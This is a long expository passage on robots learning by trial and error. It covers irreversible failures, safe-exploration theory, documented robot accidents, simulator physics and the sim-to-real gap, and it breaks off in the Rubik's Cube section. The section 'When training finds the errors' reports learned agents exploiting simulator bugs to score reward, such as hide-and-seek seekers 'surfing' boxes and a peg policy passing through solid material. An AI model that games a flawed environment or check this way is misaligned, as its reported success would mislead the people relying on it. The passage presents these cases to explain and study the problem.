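Robots can also be built to withstand failed attempts. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot designed for this purpose. It weighs 1.2 kilograms and has two motors in each leg. The motors are large for its size. They are rated for a torque of 0.82 newton-metres, and the researchers estimate that standing on two legs requires 0.66 newton-metres at the knee. The shape of the legs and the limits on the joints stop the robot from hitting itself, however randomly it moves.

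The task also avoids most resets. The robot earns a reward for walking in a given direction, and the direction reverses when it leaves a small circle, so it walks back without anyone carrying it. If it rolls over, it can keep walking on its back, as long as its knees can move through their full range. It runs on power from a wall socket, so there is no battery to recharge.

The Open Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two quite different learning methods, each tested in five trials. People occasionally had to step in, mostly to untangle the robot from its cables. One leg broke during a trial, but the design made it easy to repair, and the team fixed it within ten minutes. During development, Lupu and colleagues also dealt with cracked shells, a broken hip cover and holes worn in the feet, which they covered with rubbery printed "socks". The feet ground dust off the wooden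 floor, and the dust slowly changed how much they slipped.

The robot's parts cost about $2,200. A version with cheaper motors costs about $500, but its knees need roughly twice the torque that the motors can sustain. In a test where a heavy load held the joints still, one motor overheated and shut down after about 30 minutes. The cheaper robot still learned to walk in all five trials, so the stronger motors mainly provide a margin of safety for longer use.

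Robots that can withstand a collision may be able to learn from situations that would otherwise end an attempt. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated wheeled robots to drive around obstacles. Resetting the robots after the second collision instead of the first gave them more practice at escaping from awkward positions and raised their final success rate in an unfamiliar environment from 74% to 80%. A physical robot could train this way only if the first collision did not damage it.

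The Open Ant's designers gave up a great deal to make it tough. It is tied to the wall by cables, it needs an overhead camera to track its position, and its training circle is only 60 centimetres across. With the simpler learning method, it walked at 2 to 4 centimetres per second. It has no hands, so it cannot drop a glass or crush a piece of fruit, accidents that strong motors in a robot arm would make worse. Lupu and colleagues expect more complex robots to take much more effort to protect. They considered a humanoid early on, but someone would have had to keep stepping in to reset it.

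## Spills, breakage and injury

A robot that drops a wooden cube can try again as soon as someone puts the cube back. If it drops an egg, it needs a new egg, a clean floor and probably a clean gripper. Dropping the egg is an *irreversible failure*, meaning the system cannot return to a usable state by its own actions.

Whether a failure is irreversible depends on the robot as well as the damage. A robot that can sweep and fetch supplies can recover from more accidents than an arm bolted to a table, and a person can recover from more than either. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention-requiring failures" for accidents that only a person can put right, such as spilled water, broken glass, objects knocked out of reach and damage to the robot arm. They consider such failures inevitable in real-world practice because exploration adds randomness to the robot's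 movements.

### How failures differ by material

Liquids and powders spread when they spill. A camera can find a fallen cube, but spilled powder gets into cracks, onto the gripper and perhaps into the next sample, where it can spoil later results unnoticed. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night in search of new materials. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that a spilled sample or a jammed rack halts the work, and that the robots can't always recover without help. The system then alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can log in, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. The laboratory's AI agent interprets results and proposes experiments, which is a different job from learning to handle powder.

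A failure is worse when the robot keeps working. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *PREVENT* that mobile robots in chemistry laboratories generally operate as if everything is going to plan. Their laser scanners and force sensors help them avoid collisions, but can fail to detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle. A robot could drive through the puddle and carry the chemical to the next bench.

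Glass that a robot breaks has to be replaced. In the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, robot arms follow scripts that researchers write. A device that weighs out powders there has a glass door that opens on a software command. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that the door has broken because a programmer forgot to include that command. A robot learning to chop onions needs a new onion even after a perfect attempt, so the onion adds to c, the cost of every attempt, and not just to f, the extra cost of a failure.

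Researchers can avoid some of this expense by training robots with objects that they merely treat as fragile. Li and colleagues trained a real arm to push such an object past a wall and counted any collision with the wall as a breakage. In a simulated version of the task, even with a method designed to prevent collisions, the robot hit the wall in about 3,400 attempts during a million steps of practice, each of which would have meant replacing the object if it were real glassware.

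Cloth and cable usually survive a failure, but they tangle. A person could undo most tangles in a minute or two, but a robot that pulls on the wrong loop tightens the knot. Untangling it may be harder than the task the robot was practising, so a tangle can be a failure that the robot cannot reverse.

Stopping a robot that is working with heat or dangerous chemicals may not end the danger. A hotplate stays hot, and a volatile liquid keeps evaporating. The Hein Lab's safety software stops an experiment when it detects a forbidden command, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that this could leave an arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it. Veeramani and colleagues add that the lithium-ion batteries in mobile robots can explode if a fire reaches them. In 2021, three robots that were handling customers' orders, rather than practising, collided and started a fire at a London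 warehouse of the online grocer Ocado, and about 100 firefighters attended, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

Some objects fall without the robot detecting it, or end up where the robot can't reach them. In *Accelerating Laboratory Automation Through Robot Skill Learning For Sample Scraping* (2022), an arm used a learned skill to scrape powder from the inside of a vial. In an early trial, it toppled a vial standing outside a rack and had no way to detect the failure. In other trials, the scraper stuck in the vial and the arm couldn't pull hard enough to free it, so a person had to reset the robot. The researchers put the vials in racks and made the arm retreat whenever the vertical force passed 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms.

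Falls and violent movements can damage the robot itself. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashed while hanging from a crane during a laboratory test. The crane collapsed, equipment broke and the technicians nearby narrowly escaped injury, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). In August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). Neither accident is clear evidence about trial-and-error learning, because the first happened during a test and the second robot may have been rehearsing fixed movements.

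A robot arm that is rewarded 1 for success and 0 for failure gets the same 0 whether it misses a vial or smashes it. *LabRobFail* (2026), a set of tests for recognising failures in automated chemistry, assesses the severity of an error separately from whether the robot completed the operation. It also covers safety violations and skipped steps, which can ruin an experiment even if the robot drops nothing.

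### The assumption that every mistake is reversible

Reinforcement learning theory describes the world as a set of states, each a complete description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. Each action leads, with some probability, to another state. Some exploration methods are mathematically guaranteed to find a good policy efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these guarantees usually depend on *ergodicity*, the assumption that some policy can get from any state to any other. In an ergodic world, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

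A computer game that the player can always restart fits this assumption, and so does a coding agent's sandbox. A helicopter doesn't, because once it crashes, no commands to its rotor can repair it. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems are like this and would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well.

Whether a robot can always return to an earlier state affects how exploration methods behave, as well as what mathematicians can prove about them. Many of these methods give the robot extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If the robot can always get back, an unhelpful detour wastes only time. But in a real kitchen, a smashed jug on the floor is also an unfamiliar state, so the extra reward could steer the robot towards smashing it.

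Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety as keeping the ability to return. The user chooses a home state, such as the helicopter standing intact on the ground, and imagines recalling the robot at a random time T. An exploration policy is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot gets home from its state at time T) ≥ δ

Here δ (delta) is a probability chosen by the user. With δ set to 0.99, the helicopter must have at least a 99% chance of landing safely when it is recalled. The calculation accounts for both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. Novice pilots follow a similar rule when they stay so low that they could switch off the engine and still land safely.

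Safety depends on a robot's whole policy, so a list of forbidden states, though simpler, isn't enough. For example, crossing a patch of thin ice once may be an acceptable risk when crossing it a hundred times is not. The robot also needs to know how to recover from a failure, not just that recovery is possible. Suppose one of two valves stops a leak and the other makes it permanent. A robot that can't tell the valves apart has only an even chance of stopping the leak.

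Moldovan and Abbeel tested their approach on a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could never leave. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
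| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Caution helped it learn by keeping it free to explore, but too much caution limited what it learned. The rover with the strictest requirement learned only about a fifth as much as the one with the loosest, and requiring a guaranteed return ruled out safe exploration altogether. The best result came from accepting up to a 30% chance of losing the rover, a risk no space agency would take for a better map.

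The definition also leaves the user with a difficult choice about what the home state includes. If it describes only the robot, the robot can break every glass in the kitchen and still count as safe. If it includes the glasses, a robot that can't replace them must treat every breakage as irreversible. Injuries need a separate rule either way, because bruising someone is not an acceptable way to learn, even though the bruise heals and the world returns to its earlier state.

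### When a low average cost is still too high

Consider an invented robot practising a 20-second pour. It spills once in 200 attempts, and each spill takes 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, to clean up. Spread over all the attempts, the cleaning adds

1,800 / 200 = 9 seconds

to each one. At one spill in 20, it adds 90 seconds. In an eight-hour day, the robot could make this many attempts:

| Spills | Average cleaning time per attempt | Attempts per day |
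|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 1,440 |
| 1 in 200 | 9 s | 993 |
| 1 in 20 | 90 s | 262 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 s | 31 |

The last row is realistic for a beginner, and it shows how spills alone could make learning from scratch impractical. A robot that already pours fairly well can keep practising, because a laboratory can plan for an occasional half-hour of mopping and everything is then usable again.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying a $50,000 instrument. The average loss is only $5 per attempt. But the chance of destroying the instrument at some point in 10,000 attempts is

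1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, a recall after 10,000 attempts would find the instrument intact only 37% of the time, even though each attempt is 99.99% safe. The 580,000 grasps behind *QT-Opt* would have destroyed about 58 such instruments at this rate, if anyone had kept replacing them.

A company with a thousand of these instruments could treat the average loss of $5 per attempt as a running cost, much as an insurer does. A laboratory with only one might lose nothing for thousands of attempts, then lose the instrument and the chance to continue. Assuming a 1-in-10,000 risk is also optimistic, because in practice nobody knows the risk at the start. The risk changes as the policy learns, so a run without accidents is weak evidence that later attempts will be safe.

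Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, study this problem using a related meaning of the word, in which rewards are ergodic if the average over many robots equals the average over one robot's long life. They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where on average one trip in 100 ends with a bystander wrecking the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

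Part of the error here is counting one trip at a time. The robot earns 90 points for each direct trip it survives, so its expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ)

compared with 80n for the safe route. From the 23rd trip on, the safe route has the higher total. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore prefer the safe route too, provided that it counted rewards over a long enough period. A robot trained only to maximise its score on single trips would keep walking through the crowd.

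A longer view doesn't always solve the problem. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, but one win and one loss leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. Almost every player ends up with next to nothing, while a few huge winners keep the average high. Similarly, a fleet of robots could have a good average score even though most of them end up broken.

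Money also can't make up for every accident. The instrument might hold the only sample of a material, or the accident might blind someone. In such cases, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per attempt would be far too high, even if it added little to the average cost. Engineers then have to move the practice into a simulator, use harmless substitutes or restrict what the robot may try.

### Accidents on record

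Public records of robot accidents are patchy and mostly concern machines that follow programmed motions. Wattoo and colleagues found no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories, where robots carry out whole experiments under software control. They also found no accident figures to compare with their own.

Researchers tested their safety software on a cheap copy of the Hein Lab, built with cardboard and toy equipment. A colleague played the part of an inexperienced programmer and introduced 16 mistakes into the scripts. Six could have broken expensive equipment in the real laboratory, and another six could have damaged cheaper objects or the surroundings. In one case, changing a height setting from 0.10 to 0.08 made the arm smash a vial against its platform. These accidents were staged, so they don't show how often real ones happen, but a researcher who tried the software described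 having previously driven a robot arm into nearby equipment.

Factories have longer records of robot accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) searched the accident list of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984. Of these, 29 were fatal, a share so high that the list probably omits most minor accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Much of the difference between the two totals probably comes from what each country records, so neither gives a reliable accident rate.

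Finger injuries, including amputations, are common in accidents with stationary robots, often because the robot pins a worker's hand, according to OSHA data cited in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Experience doesn't always protect workers. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes how a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience died in 1984 after becoming trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar.

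*Robot Accident Investigation* also cites a study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006. In most of them, the robot moved unexpectedly while a worker was inside its working area, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. This is worrying for robots that learn by practising, because people often have to step in to free a stuck scraper or pick up a vial. Exploration also makes these robots' movements harder to predict than those of a programmed robot, which repeats motions that workers can get used to.

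Recent accidents with humanoids have happened in front of crowds. In June 2026, Chinese media reported that a Unitree G1 had kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, and a video shows the kick. Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim adds that another G1 injured a child in March when it swung its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi.

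Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that performances like these use programmed moves, and that engineers said the robot that kicked the boy had been working "as intended". The robot therefore performed its routine correctly and hit a child who was standing in the wrong place, rather than failing at something it was trying to learn. More practice at kicking wouldn't have prevented this unless it had included people walking up to the robot.

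Human error can also contribute. At a Chinese technology fair in 2016, a robot smashed through a glass booth and injured a visitor. A staff member had reportedly pressed the wrong button, which made the robot reverse and speed up, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 217*.

None of these injuries is known to have involved a robot learning by trial and error. That is only weak evidence that such learning is safe, because few learning robots have worked around the public so far. This may soon change. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that forecasters expect about 82,000 in 2026. Any that end up in homes will meet children who lean in close, with no stage to keep the children back.

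## Why simulators differ from the physical world

A simulated robot can drop the same glass a million times, but what it learns helps a real robot only if the simulated glass moves enough like a real one. All robot simulators simplify the physics, partly because nobody can measure everything that matters and partly because an exact calculation would be too slow.

### How a simulator computes a step

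A simulator divides time into short steps. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) simulates a cheap tabletop arm at 240 physics steps per second. The policy chooses an action 30 times per second, so each action lasts eight steps.

At each step, the program adds up the forces on every object and every part of the robot, including gravity and the pull of the motors. It checks which objects touch or overlap and works out the forces between them, including friction. The total force gives each object's acceleration a, which the program uses to update the object's velocity v and position x. For a step of length Δt, one simple rule is

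new v = v + a Δt

new x = x + (new v) Δt

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, a method called numerical integration. Real objects move continuously, so each step introduces a small error, and the errors can build up over a long task. Shorter steps reduce the errors but take more computation. Finally, the simulator produces the sensor readings by drawing what the camera would show, reporting the joint angles and often adding random noise.

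Contact is especially hard to compute. Real surfaces deform slightly when they meet, and they can stick, slip or separate within milliseconds. Simulators usually let objects overlap a little and then push them apart. The physics engine MuJoCo spreads this push over several steps, while PhysX normally removes the whole overlap in one.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that this difference can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In one attempt, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine, PhysX, wrongly calculated that the can was inside the basket's thin wall and pushed it out in one 4-millisecond step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, it flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and clearing that distance in one step requires a speed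 of 5.4 metres per second.

On five tasks with containers like this, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such a launch. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded movements with the launch slowed down, and 21 of the 40 failures became successes. Of 19 successes that included a launch, 10 also became failures, because a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. A policy trained on the original scores would have lost reward for some good placements and gained it for some bad ones. One badly chosen threshold in the collision check caused the launches. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

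### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: the *reality gap*, which is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one, and the *performance gap*, which is the difference between the same policy's results in the two.

The reality gap has two main parts. The dynamics gap measures errors in how things move:

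G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is now the robot's action. T(· | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, with one version for the simulator and one for the real world. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. E is the average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment.

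The perception gap does the same for the sensors:

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

O(· | s) gives the probability of each possible sensor reading when the world is in state s. A simulator could model the physics correctly but get these probabilities wrong, and so produce inaccurate images.

The performance gap for a policy π is

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J(π) is the average total reward the policy earns per attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0 and timing makes no difference, J is the success rate. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a performance gap of 30 percentage points.

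The averages in the first two formulas can hide a brief but important error. A simulator might predict an arm's free movement almost perfectly but be badly wrong for the tenth of a second when the fingers close on a wet handle. The dynamics gap also leaves out any situation that a policy reaches only in simulation.

The vertical bars in the third formula remove the sign, so a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a performance gap. But the simulator often overestimates how well a policy will do. When Hickok ran five policies in simulation and on the real arm, the simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher than the real ones.

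### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues match each source of error with the symptom it tends to cause:

| What the simulator assumes | What may go wrong on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Objects touch at a few points, with simple friction | Objects slip, or a grip gives way |
| Objects and robot parts never bend | The robot mishandles soft things, or its own parts vibrate |
| Motors respond at once | Movements are late, jerky or unstable, especially at speed |
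| The battery always supplies full voltage | The motors produce too little force |
| Cameras and depth sensors are nearly ideal | The robot fails to recognise objects or loses its way |
| Nothing wears out or heats up | Performance drifts over time |
| People follow simple scripts | The robot relies on reactions that real people don't have |

Friction and bending often cause problems together. In *PGDG* (2026), two-armed robots handled a cardboard object that the simulator treated as rigid. The real cardboard gave way at the surface and its edges became rounded, which reduced the robots' grip. Unexpected slipping was the most common failure in all four real-world tasks.

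Errors in simulating motors can make a robot that walks in reality fall in simulation. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, ran the same walking policy on a real two-legged robot and in two simulations. The real robot walked with a slight drift. In the first simulation, which left out friction and damping in the motors, the robot fell, and its displacement after seven seconds differed from the real robot's by 1.13 metres. For the second simulation, the researchers took a motor out of the robot, recorded its movements and adjusted the simulated motors to match, which cut the error to 0.16 metres. *AGILE* (2026), which covers training humanoids in simulation, also names motors and contact as main sources of failure during development.

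A battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power, so a robot that accelerates hard may have the least force available when it needs the most. Battery behaviour also depends on temperature, age and recent use, so simulators rarely include it.

Simulated cameras often omit lens flare and distortion, while simulated depth cameras omit the holes and noise that real ones produce around edges and on some surfaces. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), where robots learned to handle objects from a single human video, one clear cause of failure was the difference between real and simulated depth measurements. The robot's hand often blocked the camera's view of the object it was trying to grip.

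Wear is hard to simulate because it depends on each machine's history. A simulator also can't easily reproduce an oven mitt that loses its shape during the day, or a motor that gradually overheats. People are even harder to simulate. If simulated bystanders always step aside, a robot can learn to walk straight at them.

### A shove across a table

A single wrong number can be enough to cause an accident. Suppose a robot pushes a block along a table and lets go when the block is moving at speed v. The block slides until friction has used up its energy of motion:

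½ m v² = μ m g d

Here m is the block's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), d is the sliding distance, and μ is the friction coefficient, which is higher for rougher pairs of surfaces. The mass cancels out, leaving

d = v² / (2 μ g)

A block shoved across a table at 1 metre per second slides 12.7 centimetres if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.4 and 17.0 centimetres if μ is 0.3. If a glass is shoved at the same speed towards the table's edge, starting with its centre 15 centimetres away, it stays on the table in a simulator that sets μ to 0.4 but falls off the real table if μ is actually 0.3.

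Shorter time steps would barely help. With 4-millisecond steps, the integration rule above makes the distance about 2 millimetres too short, whereas the friction error changes it by more than 4 centimetres.

The right value can also be hard to find from the robot's own measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that when a block resists a push, it may be heavy, the surfaces may be rough, or both. The force needed to keep the block moving steadily is μmg, the friction coefficient times the block's weight. A 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 2.9 newtons, and so does a 0.75-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.4. An engineer who tuned the simulator to match a steady push could pick the wrong pair, and the error would appear only when the robot let go. Weighing the block would show which pair is right, but a household robot will handle many objects that nobody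 has weighed.

### Liquids, powders and cloth

A simulator can describe a rigid block by its position and orientation, but it has to divide water and cloth into many small pieces and track each one, because they change shape. Some simulators leave out water and cloth. All 138 household objects in Hickok's benchmark are rigid.

Robot simulators usually represent a liquid as particles. Position-based methods move the particles and then shift them until they are suitably spaced. This is fast but only approximates the real forces. In the material point method, the particles carry the liquid's mass and velocity, while a grid helps calculate the forces between them. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) compares simulators of both kinds. One of them, ManiSkill2, counts a pour as successful if the liquid reaches within 4 millimetres of the target level and fewer than 100 particles spill. LabUtopia,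 a chemistry simulator, instead checks whether the container has tilted past a set angle, which would not reveal a spill.

Simulating water with more particles gives more detail but takes longer. If each particle represents a cubic millimetre, a 250-millilitre glass of water needs 250,000 of them. Halving the spacing requires eight times as many particles, and usually time steps half as long, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. *Robot Pouring* (2025) ran 6,000 simulated attempts at pouring marbles 1.5 centimetres across. Marbles are a poor substitute for water because each has a volume of about 1.8 millilitres, which is too large to represent a dribble down the side of a jug.

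Powders have far too many grains for a simulator to track individually. A teaspoon of powder with grains a tenth of a millimetre across contains nearly six million of them. Simulators therefore use fewer, larger grains or treat the powder as a continuous material, and either method can fail to reproduce how real powder clumps when damp.

*Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting* (2024) measured a simulator's error for a liquid by repeating 50 simulated pours on a real arm. The typical error in volume was 10.8 millilitres, or 21% on average, and the largest was 49.3 millilitres. That might be acceptable for a drink but would ruin many chemistry experiments. The simulator predicted spills more accurately. The robot spilled less than predicted in 35 pours, by an average of 2.1 millilitres, and more than predicted in the other 15, by an average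 of 0.5 millilitres.

*FluidLab* (2023) planned movements for handling fluids in simulation and ran them on a real arm, which completed the tasks reasonably well. It suggests that more particles and better models of the materials would reduce the remaining errors. *To Stir or Not to Stir* (2019) notes that simulated liquids diverge from real ones over time, and describes a correction that tracks the real liquid with a heat-sensitive camera and moves the simulated particles to match. This can help during a real pour, but not when a robot practises entirely in simulation.

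For cloth, some simulators use a grid of small masses joined by springs. Others use finite elements, which divide the cloth into patches and calculate how each one stretches and bends. Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, compared four engines with real cloths measuring 50 by 70 centimetres. Two robot arms either flung a cloth forward or lowered it slowly onto a table and dragged it. The researchers first tuned each engine to match the recordings, with up to 500 rounds of each of two search methods. They then measured the average distance from points on the simulated cloth to the nearest points on the real one. These are the results for a towel, where lower numbers are better:

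| Comparison with the real towel | Fast fling | Slow placing |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (masses and springs) | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| SOFA (finite elements) | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| Bullet (finite elements) | 0.155 | 0.097 |
| Flex (position-based) | 0.168 | 0.080 |
| A real chequered cloth | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Even the best simulated towel was about three times as far from the real towel as a different real cloth was. Part of this difference may come from folds the camera couldn't see. The engines differed from each other much more on the fling than on the slow movement, and none of them matched the real fling precisely.

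The tests also showed that computing the cloth's motion more often doesn't always make the simulation more accurate. MuJoCo became much more accurate with shorter time steps, but Flex and SOFA did not. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues concluded that engineers need to retune every engine when they change the step length. At 100 steps per second, each step took milliseconds to compute, which they considered too slow to guide a fast movement while it was happening. Their software is now nearly three years old or older, so current engines may do better.

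### When training finds the errors

Training doesn't treat a simulator's errors as random noise. A policy's simulated score can be written as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the amount by which the simulation overrates the policy. Training favours any change that raises J_sim. The policy can become better at the task, or it can move towards situations where e is large. The second result is *simulator exploitation*. Cheap attempts make it more likely, because a search through millions of movements can turn up errors that an engineer would never notice.

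*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-known case from 2020 in which researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. After the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A person standing on a real box can't move it across the floor this way. The hiders also found an angle at which they could push a ramp straight through a wall, out of the seekers' reach.

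The reward in this game was correct, since the seekers really had found the hiders, but the physics was wrong. The same thing can happen in robot tasks. *Midas* (2022) reports that when a policy learned to put a peg in a hole using the Bullet simulator, many of its successes had the peg overlapping the solid material around the hole. A real robot making those movements would jam the peg or break something.

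Some newer simulators replace hand-written physics with a neural network that learns to predict the robot's next state. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied one built for a four-legged robot. The published recording contained 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Every simulator Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in an ordinary physics simulator. One plausible reason is that a network trained without examples of falling can't predict falls reliably. If so, engineers may need to record some failures on a physical robot before they can simulate failures this way.

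### Why an imperfect simulator can still work

Aljalbout and colleagues argue that copying reality exactly is neither possible nor necessary. In a useful simulator, the policies that engineers want to use perform about as well as they do in reality, and a policy can achieve this by not depending on details that are simulated incorrectly.

If the glass starts sliding at 0.1 metres per second instead of 1, it travels 1.3 millimetres with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and 1.7 millimetres with a coefficient of 0.3. The simulator's error in friction is the same as before, but it hardly affects a robot that pushes slowly. Engineers can encourage slower pushing by varying the friction during training, a technique called domain randomization.

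Feedback also helps, because a robot that watches the water level and stops pouring when the glass is full doesn't need to predict the flow exactly. But the robot needs time to react. The glass shoved at 1 metre per second stops or falls within about a third of a second, and the robot is no longer holding it.

More accurate predictions don't guarantee better policies. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of a published simulator, and all predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that made the robot walk. These tests took place in another simulator rather than on a real robot, but they suggest average accuracy is a poor guide to whether training will work.

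How good a simulator needs to be also depends on its purpose. Hickok's simulator overestimated how well all five policies would perform, but it ranked them in the same order as tests on the real arm, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. It could therefore help an engineer choose the best policy, but not decide whether that policy was reliable enough to use.

Lupu and colleagues tested simulation-trained walking policies on their small four-legged robot. All the policies walked in the right direction, even without domain randomization, but the fastest one in simulation ranked only sixth in reality.

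Failures can be especially hard to simulate. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes falls as chaotic, because a robot that loses its balance can fall in many different ways. This hardly matters for some lessons. For example, a simulator can end the attempt when a glass passes the edge of the table, without calculating where the pieces land.

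A robot that has to catch the glass needs accurate physics after that point. Robots can still learn some recoveries in simulation. *AGILE* trained two kinds of humanoid to stand up from the ground, and both did so in reality. But a robot lying still is much easier to simulate than a falling one.

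## Training in simulation for use on a real robot

*Sim-to-real transfer* means training a policy wholly or partly in simulation, then using it on a real robot. Engineers can make the simulator more like the robot or make the policy less sensitive to differences between the two. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, then testing the policy on the real robot, correcting the simulator and training again. Each method moves failures into software, but each also requires more computing, reduces performance or takes time on the real robot.

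### Domain randomization

*Domain randomization* trains one policy across many simulators with different physics and appearance. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for all the settings of one simulator, such as friction, masses, motor delays and lighting. Before each attempt, the program draws new settings at random from ranges that an engineer has chosen. The simulated robot makes its attempt under those settings, and the training program adjusts the policy as usual. Over many attempts, this searches for the policy π with the highest average reward:

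max over π of E_ξ [ J_ξ(π) ]

J_ξ(π) is the policy's average reward in the simulator with settings ξ, and E_ξ is the average over all the settings. This calculation doesn't involve the real robot. The engineer hopes the robot will behave enough like some of the simulators for the policy to work.

Randomization can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a robot earns more reward the closer it slides a glass to the edge of a table, 15 centimetres away, and pays a large penalty if the glass falls. If the friction coefficient is always 0.4, the robot can shove the glass at 1.05 metres per second, aiming for it to stop after 14 centimetres. If the coefficient varies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the robot can't tell its value, it has to choose a speed that is safe on the most slippery table, about 0.74 metres per second. At that speed, the glass travels only 7 centimetres on the table with a coefficient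 of 0.4.

Some methods train for the simulators in the range where the policy performs worst, instead of for the average one, which makes the policy more cautious still. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) concludes that this helps when the robot's surroundings are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly lowers performance otherwise.

The method first became popular for images. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. The following year, another team randomized mass, friction and delays in the same way, and a real robot pushed objects to their targets without further training.

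### The Rubik's Cube hand

In 2019, OpenAI applied the method to a much harder task, turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn the finger movements.

The team could not accurately simulate the cube's internal friction and springiness, and did not try to calibrate them. Instead, they used *automatic domain randomization*, which starts with fixed simulator settings and varies them over wider ranges as the policy improves. In tests on a simpler task, policies trained with wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly.

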